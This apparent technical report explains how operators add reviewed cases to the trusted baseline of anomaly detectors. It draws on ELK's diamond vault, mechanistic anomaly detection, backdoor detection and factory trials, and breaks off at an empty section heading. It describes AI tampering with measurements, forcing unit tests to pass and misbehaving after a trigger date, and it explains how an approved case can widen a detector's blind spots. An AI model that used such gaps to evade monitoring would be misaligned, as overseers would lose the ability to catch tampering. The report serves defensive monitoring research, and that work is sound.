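# Adding reviewed new cases to the trusted baseline of an anomaly detector

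## What a trusted baseline is and why it becomes incomplete

An anomaly detector compares each new case with a collection of cases that its operators treat as normal, and raises an alarm when the new case differs from them by more than a set amount. The trusted baseline is that collection, or the statistics the detector computes from it. Factories use anomaly detectors to find faulty parts, and network operators use them to find intrusions. Some AI safety researchers want to use them for the harder job of noticing when an AI system's good results come from tampered measurements. In all of these settings, the detector also flags cases that are merely new. Once a reviewer has found such a case harmless, the operators can add it to the trusted baseline, a step called absorption, so that similar cases no longer raise an alarm.

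### The diamond in the vault

The standard example of tampered measurements comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. Its core is a prediction model that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would show afterwards. People rate the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage rates best. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge by the footage alone. They give equally good ratings to footage of a diamond on its pedestal whether the diamond is there, a thief has left a fake, or something has interfered with the camera.

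The information that separates these cases is probably somewhere inside the prediction model, since a model that correctly predicts what a disabled camera will show must in some way represent that the camera is disabled. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training the model to report such facts. The obvious method is to train a question-answering component on simple scenes, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it stays accurate on complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues explain that it may not, because two different components would fit the simple scenes. One translates the model's internal representation of the vault into answers, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. If the people who label the scenes make no mistakes, both components give identical answers in training, so the data don't favour the first. The second will report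 that the diamond is safe whenever the footage is convincing enough.

Measurement tampering means making measurements look good without the good outcome they normally indicate. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, give the example of a coding model that forces its unit tests to pass instead of completing the task. They also built the vault as a family of short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond object in a list, runs code for a protector and a robber, and then takes three readings: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and the printed contents. In one program, the robber's code replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, but the protector's code has overwritten the functions that report shine and contents, so all three readings are positive even though the diamond is gone.

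Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch this without a question-answering component. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022) starts from a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really did stay in place. The method first finds the explanation for the model's predictions on those cases, called the "normal reason". For example, the explanation might be that the image is stable because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that does not change between frames. The method then checks whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction on each new case. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the image stays the same because somebody copied the diamond's appearance, so the normal reason no longer explains the prediction.

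Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be the mean of f over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation among trusted cases, and how much comes from something else.

Ordinary outlier detection flags unusual measurements, regardless of the mechanism that produced them. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, one of the researchers behind the vault example, described a factory that knows its average widget is good but cannot say in advance what a bad one looks like. The factory measures every widget and holds back any that lie more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. This works when faults show up in the measurements. Successful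 tampering produces footage that looks normal, so a detector that examines only the footage has little evidence of it. An unusual input can also be processed by a normal mechanism. For example, a model that has learned to add may receive larger numbers than any in its training data and still add them by the same procedure.

This definition depends on the word "reason", which nobody has made precise. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* states that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism and that finding one is arguably the largest part of the problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still looking for a mathematical account. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes its more recent plan, which is to monitor a model during training, detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to estimate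 how the model will behave. Existing detectors rely on statistical stand-ins for "the same reason".

### The parts of a detector

A working detector has four parts: trusted cases, features that describe each case, a score that measures how far a new case departs from the trusted ones, and a threshold above which the detector flags it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, provide a concrete instance. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt carried one of a set of "Alice-like" names, and to follow a faulty rule when it carried a "Bob-like" name. The trusted cases were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The features were mostly activations, the numbers that a network computes internally at each layer. One of the scores was the Mahalanobis distance,

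s(x) = √[(a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ)],

where a(x) is the vector of activations for case x, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over the trusted cases. The formula gives the distance from the average trusted case, scaled by how much trusted cases vary in each direction. A step along a direction in which they hardly vary counts for a lot. The detector flags x when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ.

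Other scores use the trusted cases more directly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that makes many small random changes to the network's parameters and records the loss, a measure of error, on the new case and on each trusted case. The correct answer for the new case is unknown, so the method computes its loss against the model's own output. If the losses on two cases rise and fall together, the cases probably depend on the same mechanisms inside the network. If the new case's loss does not rise and fall with that of any trusted case, the new case has no precedent in the baseline, and the method marks it as anomalous.

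Any such detector makes two kinds of error. It can flag a benign case, which is a false alarm, or fail to flag a tampered or harmful one, which is a missed case. With the features and the baseline fixed, raising the threshold τ gives fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and lowering it does the opposite.

Most of the problems discussed below come from benign novelty, meaning cases that are new to the detector but involve no tampering. Keenan and colleagues tested their method mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model to behaviour chosen by an attacker, but they also report preliminary evidence that it picks out images unlike those the network learned from. This range is useful, but it could also be a problem for someone running a vault, because the method may flag unfamiliar images that have nothing wrong with them.

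Johnston and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. In the original version of their test, every normal prompt said "Alice" and every faulty one said "Bob", so a detector could do well just by flagging any name other than Alice. When they added more names, so that harmless test prompts also contained unfamiliar ones, detection got worse or at least did not improve on any task except modular addition. The harmless prompts in the new version were also harder than the trusted ones. Under these conditions, the Mahalanobis score on activations ranked a random faulty case above a random harmless one about 82 percent of the time for one model and 74 percent for another, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The detector therefore carries some information about the mechanism, but far too little for anyone to rely on its alarms without review.

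### Why a baseline fixed at launch falls behind

The first cause is the size of the starting sample. Xu argues that false alarms can stay rare as long as the world does not change. The argument assumes that trusted and new cases come independently from the same source, and that the detector flags every mechanism absent from its n trusted cases. A mechanism common enough to cause many alarms would almost certainly have appeared in the sample, so the rate of false alarms should be on the order of 1/n. This estimate comes from reasoning rather than measurement. The probability that a harmless mechanism with probability p is absent from the sample and then appears in the next case is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than about 0.37/n.

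But that is the rate for one mechanism, and a real system may have hundreds. If half of all activity in the vault consists of 500 rare routines, each with a probability of one in a thousand, a detector with 1,000 trusted cases flags about 18 percent of new cases. All of them are harmless, and the vault's activity has not changed. With 2,000 trusted cases, the detector flags about 7 percent. Xu proposes sampling more and retraining, which works but is already a way of growing the baseline.

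The sample is also narrow, and making it larger does not by itself fix this, because people can vouch only for cases they understand, which tend to be the easy ones. Roger and colleagues built their trusted vault programs from 29 easy action templates and their untrusted programs from those plus 76 harder ones. Among the untrusted training programs in which every reading is positive, genuine cases outnumber tampered ones by four to one. That ratio is a design choice, not an estimate of how often tampering would occur in practice. Still, many of the genuine programs can contain actions that appear in no trusted program, so a detector that flagged every unfamiliar action would raise many false alarms.

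A trusted baseline can become incomplete because the world changes, and a larger initial sample would not prevent this. An example from Xu shows why the problem is hard to fix. Suppose an AI system checks the date and behaves well only until day 50, and training stops at day 40. A detector can catch the change if it flags any quantity that was constant during training and later takes a new value. But the same rule raises an alarm in 2024 if all the trusted cases come from before 2023. The rule cannot distinguish the new year from the planned misbehavior, because in both cases a previously constant quantity has changed. Changes in the data a deployed system receives, or in what those data mean, are called concept drift and take several forms.

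The monitored system changes too. Johnston and colleagues fitted their detectors to the activations of particular trained models. If the developer retrains such a model, an old, harmless prompt can produce new activations, while μ and Σ still describe the previous model. A small sample causes steady false alarms from the first day, and changes in the world and the model add more. Unless those changes reverse, a detector with a fixed baseline will tend to flag a growing share of harmless cases.

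### A new procedure in the vault

Suppose the vault's operators collect their trusted cases during the first month, when the diamond never leaves its pedestal. In the fourth month their insurer asks for regular inspections. A guard lifts the diamond, an appraiser weighs it, and the guard puts it back. For a minute the pressure plate under the pedestal reads zero and the guard's back hides the stone from the camera, then everything looks as it did before. The diamond is safe, but it is on camera because somebody returned it, while in every trusted case it was on camera because it had never moved. The detector flags the inspection, as it should, since a thief who swapped the stone for a fake would leave almost the same record. A reviewer checks the appraiser's certificate and finds nothing wrong, but the detector flags the next inspection too.

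The Alignment Research Center identified a version of this problem when it proposed the method. If nobody tries to rob the vault during training, the diamond is always safe because nobody touched it. If the AI system later stops a real robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag sensor tampering.

ARC's suggested solution uses two sensors. Xu illustrates it with a camera and a scale, each of which registers a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If the sensors were independent, both would register a diamond in a quarter of cases. Instead, both do in half, because a real diamond sets off both. A detector could then check only whether the two readings still have that common cause, and ignore how the diamond got there. The defence and the inspection would both pass, while tampering with each sensor separately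 would not. If this worked, operators would have much less need to add cases to the baseline. But it depends on the missing theory of explanations, and in 2022 ARC had mostly set the approach aside until that theory was further along.

Operators of existing detectors have three cruder options. The first is to leave the baseline unchanged and put up with the alarms. ARC gives some grounds for thinking this tolerable, since a system limited to familiar mechanisms can still do a great deal, and for some purposes it is enough to flag every unfamiliar situation for human review. But every inspection would then need a review for as long as the vault is open, by reviewers who have learned to expect that nothing is wrong.

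They can also raise the threshold everywhere. Suppose ordinary days score between 2 and 4, an inspection scores 9, a screen placed in front of the camera scores 8, and the threshold is 6. Raising the threshold to 10 stops alerts for inspections, but it also stops alerts for the screen, even though no reviewer has ever cleared anything like it.

They can instead add the inspection that the reviewer approved to the trusted baseline. If similar cases in the baseline lower the detector's score, later inspections will score below 6, while the screen, which has little in common with them, will stay near 8. This is more selective than a higher threshold, which is the reason to consider it. But a thief's swap disguised as an inspection will now score lower too. And if the appraiser at the first inspection was the thief, the baseline now contains a theft that the reviewer approved.

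## How an approved case changes the detector

Once the reviewer has approved the inspection, the vault's operators have to update the detector's numbers to reflect that judgement about one event. The update affects the scores of later cases, including cases that nobody has reviewed. The extent of the effect depends on how the detector stores its baseline.

### The review loop

The detector scores a new case and flags it. A reviewer then approves it, rejects it or leaves it undecided, and the operators store the case with the decision. After an approval, they also update the baseline, recompute the threshold and rescore the cases still waiting for review, since some of those may now pass.

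*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) describes such a loop for factory cameras. In each round, the program scores all the images, picks one that the detector has classified wrongly, and prompts for a single label, "normal" or "defect". It then edits the stored examples of normal appearance and scores everything again. The experiments used the benchmark's own labels in place of a person, so the program could select from all the errors, including defects that the detector had missed. A reviewer who works from alarms sees only flagged cases, so in practice the loop corrects false alarms, and missed cases are found only if somebody also checks a sample of the cases that passed.

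Only an approval should add anything to the baseline. A rejected case stays out but can still be useful. Keenan and colleagues note that operators who have collected anomalous samples can treat a new case's resemblance to them as evidence against it. The factory loop does not let reviewers answer "undecided", although Abbas and colleagues propose that a live trial should test an option to escalate a case without applying a correction. Without such an option, a reviewer who cannot explain a case must still label it, and the label "normal" puts it into the baseline. If nobody can trace the appraiser's certificate, the inspection should stay out of the baseline until somebody has spoken to the appraiser.

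The detector needs a separate rule for setting its threshold. Abbas and colleagues use the 90th percentile of the scores of known normal images and recompute it after every correction, so about one in ten of those images will lie above the threshold however large the baseline grows. New entries generally lower the scores of normal images, which lowers the threshold too. The benefit of adding cases is this lower threshold, which can catch defects that used to pass. It can also flag an image whose own score has not changed. Operators who mainly want fewer alarms would have to keep the threshold fixed.

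Keenan and colleagues mention two other rules for setting the threshold. One sets it so that the detector flags a chosen share of the trusted cases, such as 5 percent. The other adjusts it to the running scores of incoming cases, which would let unreviewed cases influence the threshold. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), who built the original Alice and Bob models, did not choose a threshold. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they reported only how well the scores rank cases. They point out that a threshold would depend on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed anomaly. It would also be hard to set when the trusted cases are all easy questions and the detector should accept truthful answers to hard ones too. Absorption could help because approved hard cases would join the sample that operators use to set the threshold.

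### What the operators need to store

Some detectors could discard an approved case after using it. In the experiments by Johnston and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector needed only the mean and covariance of the trusted activations in each layer. The researchers saved the activations of every trusted case for another detector, the local outlier factor, which compares how densely the trusted cases lie around a new case with how densely they lie around its neighbours.

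Operators have reason to store more about each approved case than either detector requires. They need the raw input because features are specific to the model that produced them and must be recomputed after retraining. They need the features so they can subtract the case from the mean and covariance if the approval turns out to be wrong. They need the model version to know which stored features they can compare with each other.

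The record should also name the reviewer and include the evidence behind the decision, such as the appraiser's certificate and how the reviewer checked it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, illustrate the need with intrusion-detection rules written in Sigma, a shared format for searching computer logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainer adds an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alarm. Adding an exclusion takes little effort, but removing it later requires somebody to know what it was for, whether the original circumstance still holds, and whether anything now depends on it.

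One example is a Sigma rule that watches for deleted or disabled Windows scheduled tasks. Upgrades of the Defender antivirus program set off the rule because they remove Defender's tasks and add them again, so the maintainer added an exclusion and wrote the reason next to it. Neither the rule nor its repository records when anyone should reconsider the exclusion. A Sigma exclusion is a handwritten condition, not an absorbed case, but operators who want to undo an approval face the same questions. In the vault example, they might record that the approval holds as long as the insurer requires inspections.

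### Updating a Gaussian baseline

Suppose the baseline consists of n trusted cases with mean μ and covariance Σ, calculated with divisor n. Let d = a(x) − μ be the difference between the approved case's features and the old mean. After absorption,

μ′ = μ + d/(n + 1),

Σ′ = [n/(n + 1)] Σ + [n/(n + 1)²] ddᵀ.

The mean moves a small step towards the approved case. The first term of the new covariance shrinks the old spread slightly, and the second stretches it along the line from the old mean to the approved case. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (Guillot, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues, 2026) uses running updates of this kind as a benchmark. Its printed covariance formula omits an overall factor of n/(n + 1), a difference of about one percent at n = 100.

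The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of Σ′, which is slow to recalculate when there are many features. Because the update adds only one product ddᵀ, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one. *Cost Trade-offs in Matrix Inversion Updates for Streaming Outlier Detection* (2026) applies that formula to a related detector, along with the Woodbury identity, which handles several new points at once.

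Combining these updates gives a simple result for the approved case itself. If it scored s before absorption, its new score s′ satisfies

s′² = n s² / (n + 1 + s²).

With 100 trusted cases, adding an approved case with a score of 6 lowers its score to 5.13. With 10,000 trusted cases, the score falls only to 5.99, so a single approval has almost no effect on a large baseline. In a very small baseline, one approval can have too much effect. The right-hand side is always less than n, so with nine or fewer trusted cases and a threshold of 3, adding the approved case always brings its score below the threshold, however extreme it was.

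If the operators absorb k copies of the case, the score becomes

s′² = n s² / [n + k(1 + s²)],

and the case falls to a threshold τ once k reaches n(s²/τ² − 1)/(1 + s²). For a score of 6 and a threshold of 3, that is about 8 percent of the original baseline: 9 copies when n is 100, and 811 when n is 10,000. Operators who don't want to review hundreds of inspections can give each approval more weight. *Real-time Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Data Streams* (2022) uses a more general covariance update, αC + βvvᵀ, in which α weights the old covariance C and β weights the new vector v. A larger β has much the same effect on the spread as absorbing extra copies.

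The stretch applies in both directions, because ddᵀ is the same for d and −d. If the plate under the pedestal reads unusually low during an approved inspection, the detector will tolerate more low readings and also more high ones, even though no reviewer has seen a high one. Scores for deviations unrelated to the approved one rise slightly, because the spread in other directions has shrunk.

Guillot and colleagues replace the mean and covariance with estimates that outliers affect much less. In their update for the centre of the data, an observation far from the centre moves the estimate no further than a nearby one, for a given step size. That limits the damage from a bad case, but also the effect of a good one, since an approved case usually starts out as an outlier. Operators with such a detector would probably keep seeing alarms for inspections long after they started adding inspection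 cases to the baseline.

### Adding to a memory bank

A memory bank keeps examples of normal appearance instead of summarising them. Abbas and colleagues use PatchCore, a detector for inspecting manufactured parts, which passes each image through a fixed, pretrained network. The network divides the image into 784 overlapping patches and describes each with 1,536 numbers. For a patch p, let d₉(p) be its average distance to the nine nearest entries in the bank M. The image's score is that of its worst patch:

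s(x) = max d₉(p), taken over all patches p in P(x),

where P(x) is the set of patches in image x. When the reviewer approves a flagged image, the program inserts its patches:

M′ = M ∪ P(x).

Adding entries to the bank can't increase any patch's distance to its nearest neighbours. It lowers a patch's score only if a new entry is closer than one of the nine neighbours the detector was using before. Because the highest-scoring patch determines the image's score, an image with two unusual regions passes only when the bank has entries close to both.

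One approval can still more than double the size of the bank. For toothbrushes, the program starts with 470 entries sampled from the training patches, and a single approved image adds 784. Abbas and colleagues also test a version that inserts only patches sufficiently far from the existing entries. In either version, if the bank would exceed 12,000 entries, the program keeps a random selection. This can delete original trusted entries as well as approved ones, so operators who want to compare the grown bank with the original need to keep a separate copy of the original.

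The bank also does not store where in the image a patch came from. If the vault used this detector, approving the inspection would add patches of the guard's dark jacket from when his back hid the diamond. The bank would store only how the jacket looked, not that the reviewer had approved a guard doing a particular job at a particular time. Patches of a dark cloth hung over the pedestal at night might then closely match the jacket patches.

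### Influence-based attribution

Influence-based attribution, the method of Keenan and colleagues described earlier, makes small changes to a model's parameters to assess how far the trusted samples can explain its output. It divides the trusted samples into a sampling set, which guides the parameter changes, and a reference set for the comparison. Each step moves the parameters to reduce the loss on a small batch from the sampling set, pulls them back towards their trained values, and adds random noise.

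To compare two inputs z and z′, the method uses the correlation between their losses across these steps. The underlying covariance is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, H measures how sharply the trusted loss curves in each parameter direction, and β and γ control how far the parameters can move. Two inputs have a high covariance when their losses depend on the same parameter directions, especially directions that the parameters can move along without much effect on the trusted loss. Keenan and colleagues use correlation by default because losses on anomalous inputs often swing widely, and these swings can dominate the raw covariance.

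The simplest attribution score is the average correlation with the n reference samples,

A(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ρ(x, zᵢ),

and a low value means that the trusted samples explain little of the model's behaviour on x. For image classifiers, the method can instead average the correlations within each class and take the highest class average.

Keenan and colleagues did not study the absorption of reviewed cases, so the effect of adding one has to be inferred from the formula. If the operators add an approved case z to the reference set, the new score is

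A′(x) = [nA(x) + ρ(x, z)]/(n + 1).

The language-model tests used 313 reference samples. If a later inspection has an average correlation of 0.1 with those samples and 0.9 with the approved inspection, adding the approved inspection to the reference set raises the later one's score only from 0.1 to 0.103, and the detector will almost certainly flag it again. If the operators use the highest group average instead, the score rises to about 0.13 when the approved case joins an existing group of 30, and to 0.9 when it has its own group. With this detector, the choice of group may matter more than the approval itself.

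The inference has some indirect support. Keenan and colleagues put backdoored images into the reference set and found that detection of a trigger got worse when the added images had the same trigger, but barely changed when they had a different one. So an added sample seems to weaken detection mainly of cases that use the same mechanism, even if they look different from the sample.

The operators would have to run the approved input through the model at every sampled parameter setting (1,000 in the language-model tests). Stored activations from one earlier run cannot replace the raw input. Adding the case to the sampling set as well would be a larger change, because it would alter the sampled settings themselves and could affect every score.

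### One approval in one dimension

To see how detectors differ, suppose a one-dimensional baseline has 100 values with mean 0 and variance 1, and the detector flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. A reviewer then approves a flagged case with a value of 6.

After the approved value, 6, is added to the baseline once, the mean is 6/101, or about 0.06. The variance is 100/101 + (100/101²) × 36, or about 1.34, so the standard deviation is about 1.16. The limits move from −3 and 3 to about −3.42 and 3.54. The detector still flags 6, but it no longer flags 3.5 or −3.4, which the reviewer has never seen.

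For comparison, suppose the trusted values run from −2.5 to 2.5 without large gaps, and a nearest-neighbour detector flags any value more than 0.5 from the closest trusted one. This detector starts with the same limits, −3 and 3. Adding 6 to the trusted values creates a second accepted range, from 5.5 to 6.5, and changes nothing elsewhere.

| Change to the detector | Accepted values | Is 6 flagged? | Is −5 flagged? |
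|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 to 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian, 1 copy of 6 | −3.42 to 3.54 | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian, 8 copies of 6 | −5.08 to 5.97 | Yes | No |
| Gaussian, 9 copies of 6 | −5.23 to 6.22 | No | No |
| Nearest neighbour, 1 copy of 6 | −3 to 3 and 5.5 to 6.5 | No | Yes |
| Gaussian with its threshold raised to 6 | −6 to 6 | No | No |

The Gaussian detector accepts 6 only after nine copies of it have been added to the baseline. By the eighth copy, it already accepts −5, although no reviewer has approved anything below zero. Guillot and colleagues call the general problem masking, in which some outliers distort the estimates and so conceal others. Masking is usually a concern with outliers that enter the data unnoticed, but outliers that a reviewer has approved distort the estimates in the same way.

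The nearest-neighbour result depends on using only the closest entry. If the detector averaged the distances to the nine closest entries, as the factory system does, a single copy of the approved case would not be enough here. One distance would fall to zero, but the other eight would still be at least 3.5. This is less of a problem with photographs, because one approval can add many similar patches.

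### How much one approval covers

In each of these detectors, an approval applies to more than the case the reviewer examined. This is necessary because a detector that accepted only exact copies would flag every later inspection. The features and the score, rather than the reviewer, determine which other cases the approval covers. Depending on them, approving a value of 6 can also approve values near 6, negative values, or a deviation in the opposite direction on another sensor that usually moves with the first.

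The problem also arises when a person writes the boundary explicitly, as the Defender exclusion shows. The rule covers seven groups of scheduled tasks, including those for BitLocker disk encryption and System Restore. Defender upgrades were causing false alarms, so the maintainer excluded every event in which the acting account's name ends in a dollar sign, which marks a machine account. This stopped the false alarms, but it also stopped the rule from raising an alarm when a machine account deletes the BitLocker or System Restore tasks.

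An attacker may be able to fall inside such a boundary on purpose. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined exclusions that match on a file path and found that a program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1 percent of them by choosing its filename. That figure comes from handwritten security rules and cannot be applied to a learned detector. But the vault raises the same question of which features made the approved inspection acceptable to the detector, and whether a thief could reproduce them.

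The same update rule can help one detector and ruin another, which suggests that operators should check its effect on each detector separately. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) tests several detectors on SWaT, a set of industrial control recordings from a water-treatment testbed, and refits their reference data every hour from the trailing 12 hours. It measures the probability that an attack scores higher than a normal moment. The updates raised this probability from 0.848 to 0.921 for one detector and lowered it from 0.887 to 0.518, close to guessing, for another. These refits were automatic, with no reviewer, so the size of the effect may be different for approved cases.

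### Moving the threshold instead

Operators can also use a reviewer's decisions to adjust the threshold and leave the baseline unchanged. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) ask a person to label every flagged case and a small random share of the cases that passed. They use these labels to estimate how often the detector accepts an abnormal case as normal. They call this error a false positive, but in this report it is a missed case. They then choose the threshold using an upper confidence bound on the rate of these errors, to allow for uncertainty in the estimate.

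This gives the operators an estimate of how many abnormal cases are getting through, which absorption alone does not provide. But a new threshold leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it cannot clear the vault's inspection without also clearing the lower-scoring screen. Absorption can reverse their order if the detector treats the two as different. The one-dimensional Gaussian barely distinguishes one deviation from another. Nine absorptions, which require nine reviews, bring its limits close to those the operators would get by doubling the threshold.

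A detector can also update both its scoring function and its threshold. In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) use human labels to do this, with statistical bounds that allow for scores that change over time. Their guarantee on missed cases assumes that the experts label cases correctly and that the mix of incoming cases stays stable. If the mix shifts, they suggest detecting the change and restarting the procedure.

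## What absorption gains in measured trials

Approving a case lowers the scores of similar cases. This helps only if the detector then gets better at separating harmless cases from harmful ones, including cases nobody has reviewed. Abbas and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with the factory loop described above. Their trial is the closest in this section to a test of absorption itself, because the others rely partly or entirely on what reviewers learn about abnormal cases.

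### How the factory trial worked

The trial used MVTec AD, a public collection of 5,354 photographs of manufactured goods. It has 15 categories, from toothbrushes and screws to carpet and leather, and 73 types of defect. PatchCore built its memory bank from the training photographs, which show only good items. The review loop then ran on the test photographs, which show both good and defective items, using a simulated reviewer that was always right. The program added the patches of approved images to the bank and removed a few entries whenever the detector had missed a defect.

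For each run, the researchers put 70 percent of a category's test images into a review pool and held out the other 30 percent. Only images from the pool could enter the bank. After every correction, the program rescored the held-out images to test whether the correction helped with images the loop had never used. The researchers repeated this with 20 random splits per category.

The trials measured AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random defective image higher than a random normal one. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the results show how well the detector ranks images, not how many false alarms a factory would avoid.

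Some of the test sets are very small. The toothbrush set has 42 photographs, 12 of them normal, so each held-out set has about four normal images. On single splits, the change in toothbrush AUROC ranged from −0.03 to +0.31. Averaging over 20 splits removes much of this noise, but all 20 reuse the same 42 photographs. The significance tests treat the splits as independent, so they probably overstate how certain the results are.

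### Starting from ten images

The largest gains came when the detector started with very little data. Abbas and colleagues built a bank from ten normal images, which PatchCore compressed to 78 patches, and allowed up to 90 reviews. AUROC rose significantly in 12 of the 15 categories and fell significantly in none.

They also compared each corrected bank with an uncorrected bank built from all the training photographs. For metal nuts, the ten-image bank started at 0.677 and the full bank scored 0.900, a gap of 0.223. Corrections raised the small bank's score by 0.250, or 112 percent of the gap. Across the 11 categories with a gap large enough to measure, the median gain was 66 percent of the gap. The mean was 80 percent, raised by three categories in which the corrected bank outscored the full bank.

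In trials by Abbas and colleagues, a bank of ten samples with corrections clearly outperformed the full uncorrected bank only for metal nuts, which have 220 training photographs, and toothbrushes, which have 60. The uncorrected full bank stayed ahead in ten categories. Their conclusion that ten samples plus corrections outperform hundreds without them is therefore too broad. They also point out that correcting the full bank gave better results than correcting the small one.

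Some categories needed many reviews for a modest gain. Capsules, for example, took an average of 80 reviews to close 37 percent of the gap. The capsule review pool had only about 16 normal images, and the loop reviews each image at most once, so at least 64 of those reviews must have gone to missed defects. Those reviews probably contributed little because the correction for missed defects doesn't work, as explained below.

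### Correcting a complete bank

When the bank already held patches from all the training photographs, the results were mixed. Five categories began with an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher and barely changed. The table gives the average held-out AUROC for the other ten. Its last two columns show how corrections changed the full bank's AUROC, first when the program inserted every patch of an approved image and then when it used a filter called the novelty gate.

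| Category | Ten-image bank | Ten-image bank, corrected | Full bank | Full bank: change without gate | Full bank: change with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.732 | 0.904 | 0.826 | +0.146 | +0.101 |
| Metal nut | 0.677 | 0.927 | 0.900 | +0.098 | +0.089 |
| Zipper | 0.750 | 0.864 | 0.877 | +0.054 | +0.051 |
| Screw | 0.467 | 0.671 | 0.870 | +0.040 | +0.048 |
| Capsule | 0.560 | 0.699 | 0.940 | −0.009 | +0.003 |
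| Tile | 0.968 | 0.972 | 0.981 | −0.013 | −0.001 |
| Cable | 0.756 | 0.866 | 0.926 | −0.019 | +0.006 |
| Pill | 0.579 | 0.791 | 0.928 | −0.023 | +0.007 |
| Transistor | 0.656 | 0.857 | 0.962 | −0.024 | +0.005 |
| Grid | 0.681 | 0.719 | 0.866 | −0.047 | −0.031 |

In the four categories that improved, the original banks did not cover the full range of normal appearance. For toothbrushes, nearly all the gain came from one or two insertions, since a single image can add more patches than the original bank contained. Without the gate, the other six categories stayed flat or got worse, with statistically significant declines for grid, pill, tile and transistor.

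Abbas and colleagues attribute the declines to redundant patches. In these six categories the bank already covered most normal appearance, so most of the patches the program added were near-duplicates of existing entries. Near-duplicates can still change a score because the detector averages the distances to the nine nearest entries. Suppose that, of the nine entries nearest to a patch showing a faint scratch, one is close and eight are distant. If the program adds a cluster of entries near the close one, they replace the distant eight in the average, which falls and makes the scratch harder to detect. The researchers also tested whether the random deletions that keep the bank under its size limit caused the declines, but removing the limit made a significant difference only for transistors.

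### The novelty gate

The novelty gate inserts a patch p from an approved image only if

min ‖p − m‖ > τₙ, taken over all entries m in the bank M.

The program sets τₙ once, before the first correction, to the median distance between patches of the normal images in the review pool and their nearest bank entries. The gate leaves out any patch closer than τₙ to its nearest entry because it would add little coverage.

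The gate admitted an average of 65 of the 784 patches per approved tile image and 78 per transistor image, compared with 271 for metal nuts. It removed the significant declines for tile, pill and transistor, and all five categories other than grid did significantly better with the gate than without it. The four categories that had improved still did, although the improvement for toothbrushes shrank by about a third. The exact cut-off was not critical, although setting τₙ at the 25th percentile instead of the median protected the declining categories less well, and setting it at the 75th lost about half of the gain for metal nuts.

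Results on grid still got worse, even though the gate admitted 230 patches per approved grid image to the baseline, almost as many as for zippers. Abbas and colleagues conclude that missing coverage does not cause grid's errors, but they do not identify what does.

The gate needs information that a working factory may not have. The program calculated the median from every normal image in the review pool, so it relied on labels for images that the simulated reviewer had not yet seen. Operators would need a separate set of known normal images to calculate the median. The gate also does not check approvals. If a reviewer approves a defective item by mistake, the gate is likely to let in the patches showing the defect, because it admits patches that are far from the bank.

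Even without the gate, corrections to the ten-image bank produced significant gains in 11 categories and no significant losses. The results suggest that absorption helps more when the baseline is missing more normal variation. The vault's baseline from its first month, when the diamond never moved, lacks a lot of it. But each MVTec category shows one kind of product in front of one camera, and an AI system's harmless behaviour may vary far more.

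### Why scores on reviewed images mislead

In the six categories that stayed flat or declined, AUROC in the review pool went up, reaching 1.000 on every split for toothbrushes. It rose because the program later compares an approved image with copies of that image's own patches, so the image gets a low score whether or not the detector has improved at anything else.

An invented example shows how accuracy in the pool can rise while accuracy on new images falls. Suppose a normal image in the pool scores 7 and a defective one scores 6, while in the held-out set a normal image scores 4 and a defective one 4.5. Defective images should score higher, so the detector ranks the pool pair wrongly and the held-out pair correctly. The reviewer approves the normal image in the pool, and its score drops to 1. The defective pool image stays near 6, so the detector now ranks that pair correctly. But the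 held-out defect resembles part of the approved image, so its score falls to 3.5. The held-out normal image stays near 4, so the detector now ranks the held-out pair wrongly.

The vault's operators could make the same mistake. If they add ten approved inspections to the baseline and then test the detector on those ten, it will probably pass them all, even if it has become worse at telling the next inspection from a theft. They would need to test it on inspections and simulated thefts that they never add to the baseline. Abbas and colleagues recommend tracking a held-out sample during deployment and stopping corrections if its scores get worse.

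### What the reviews cost

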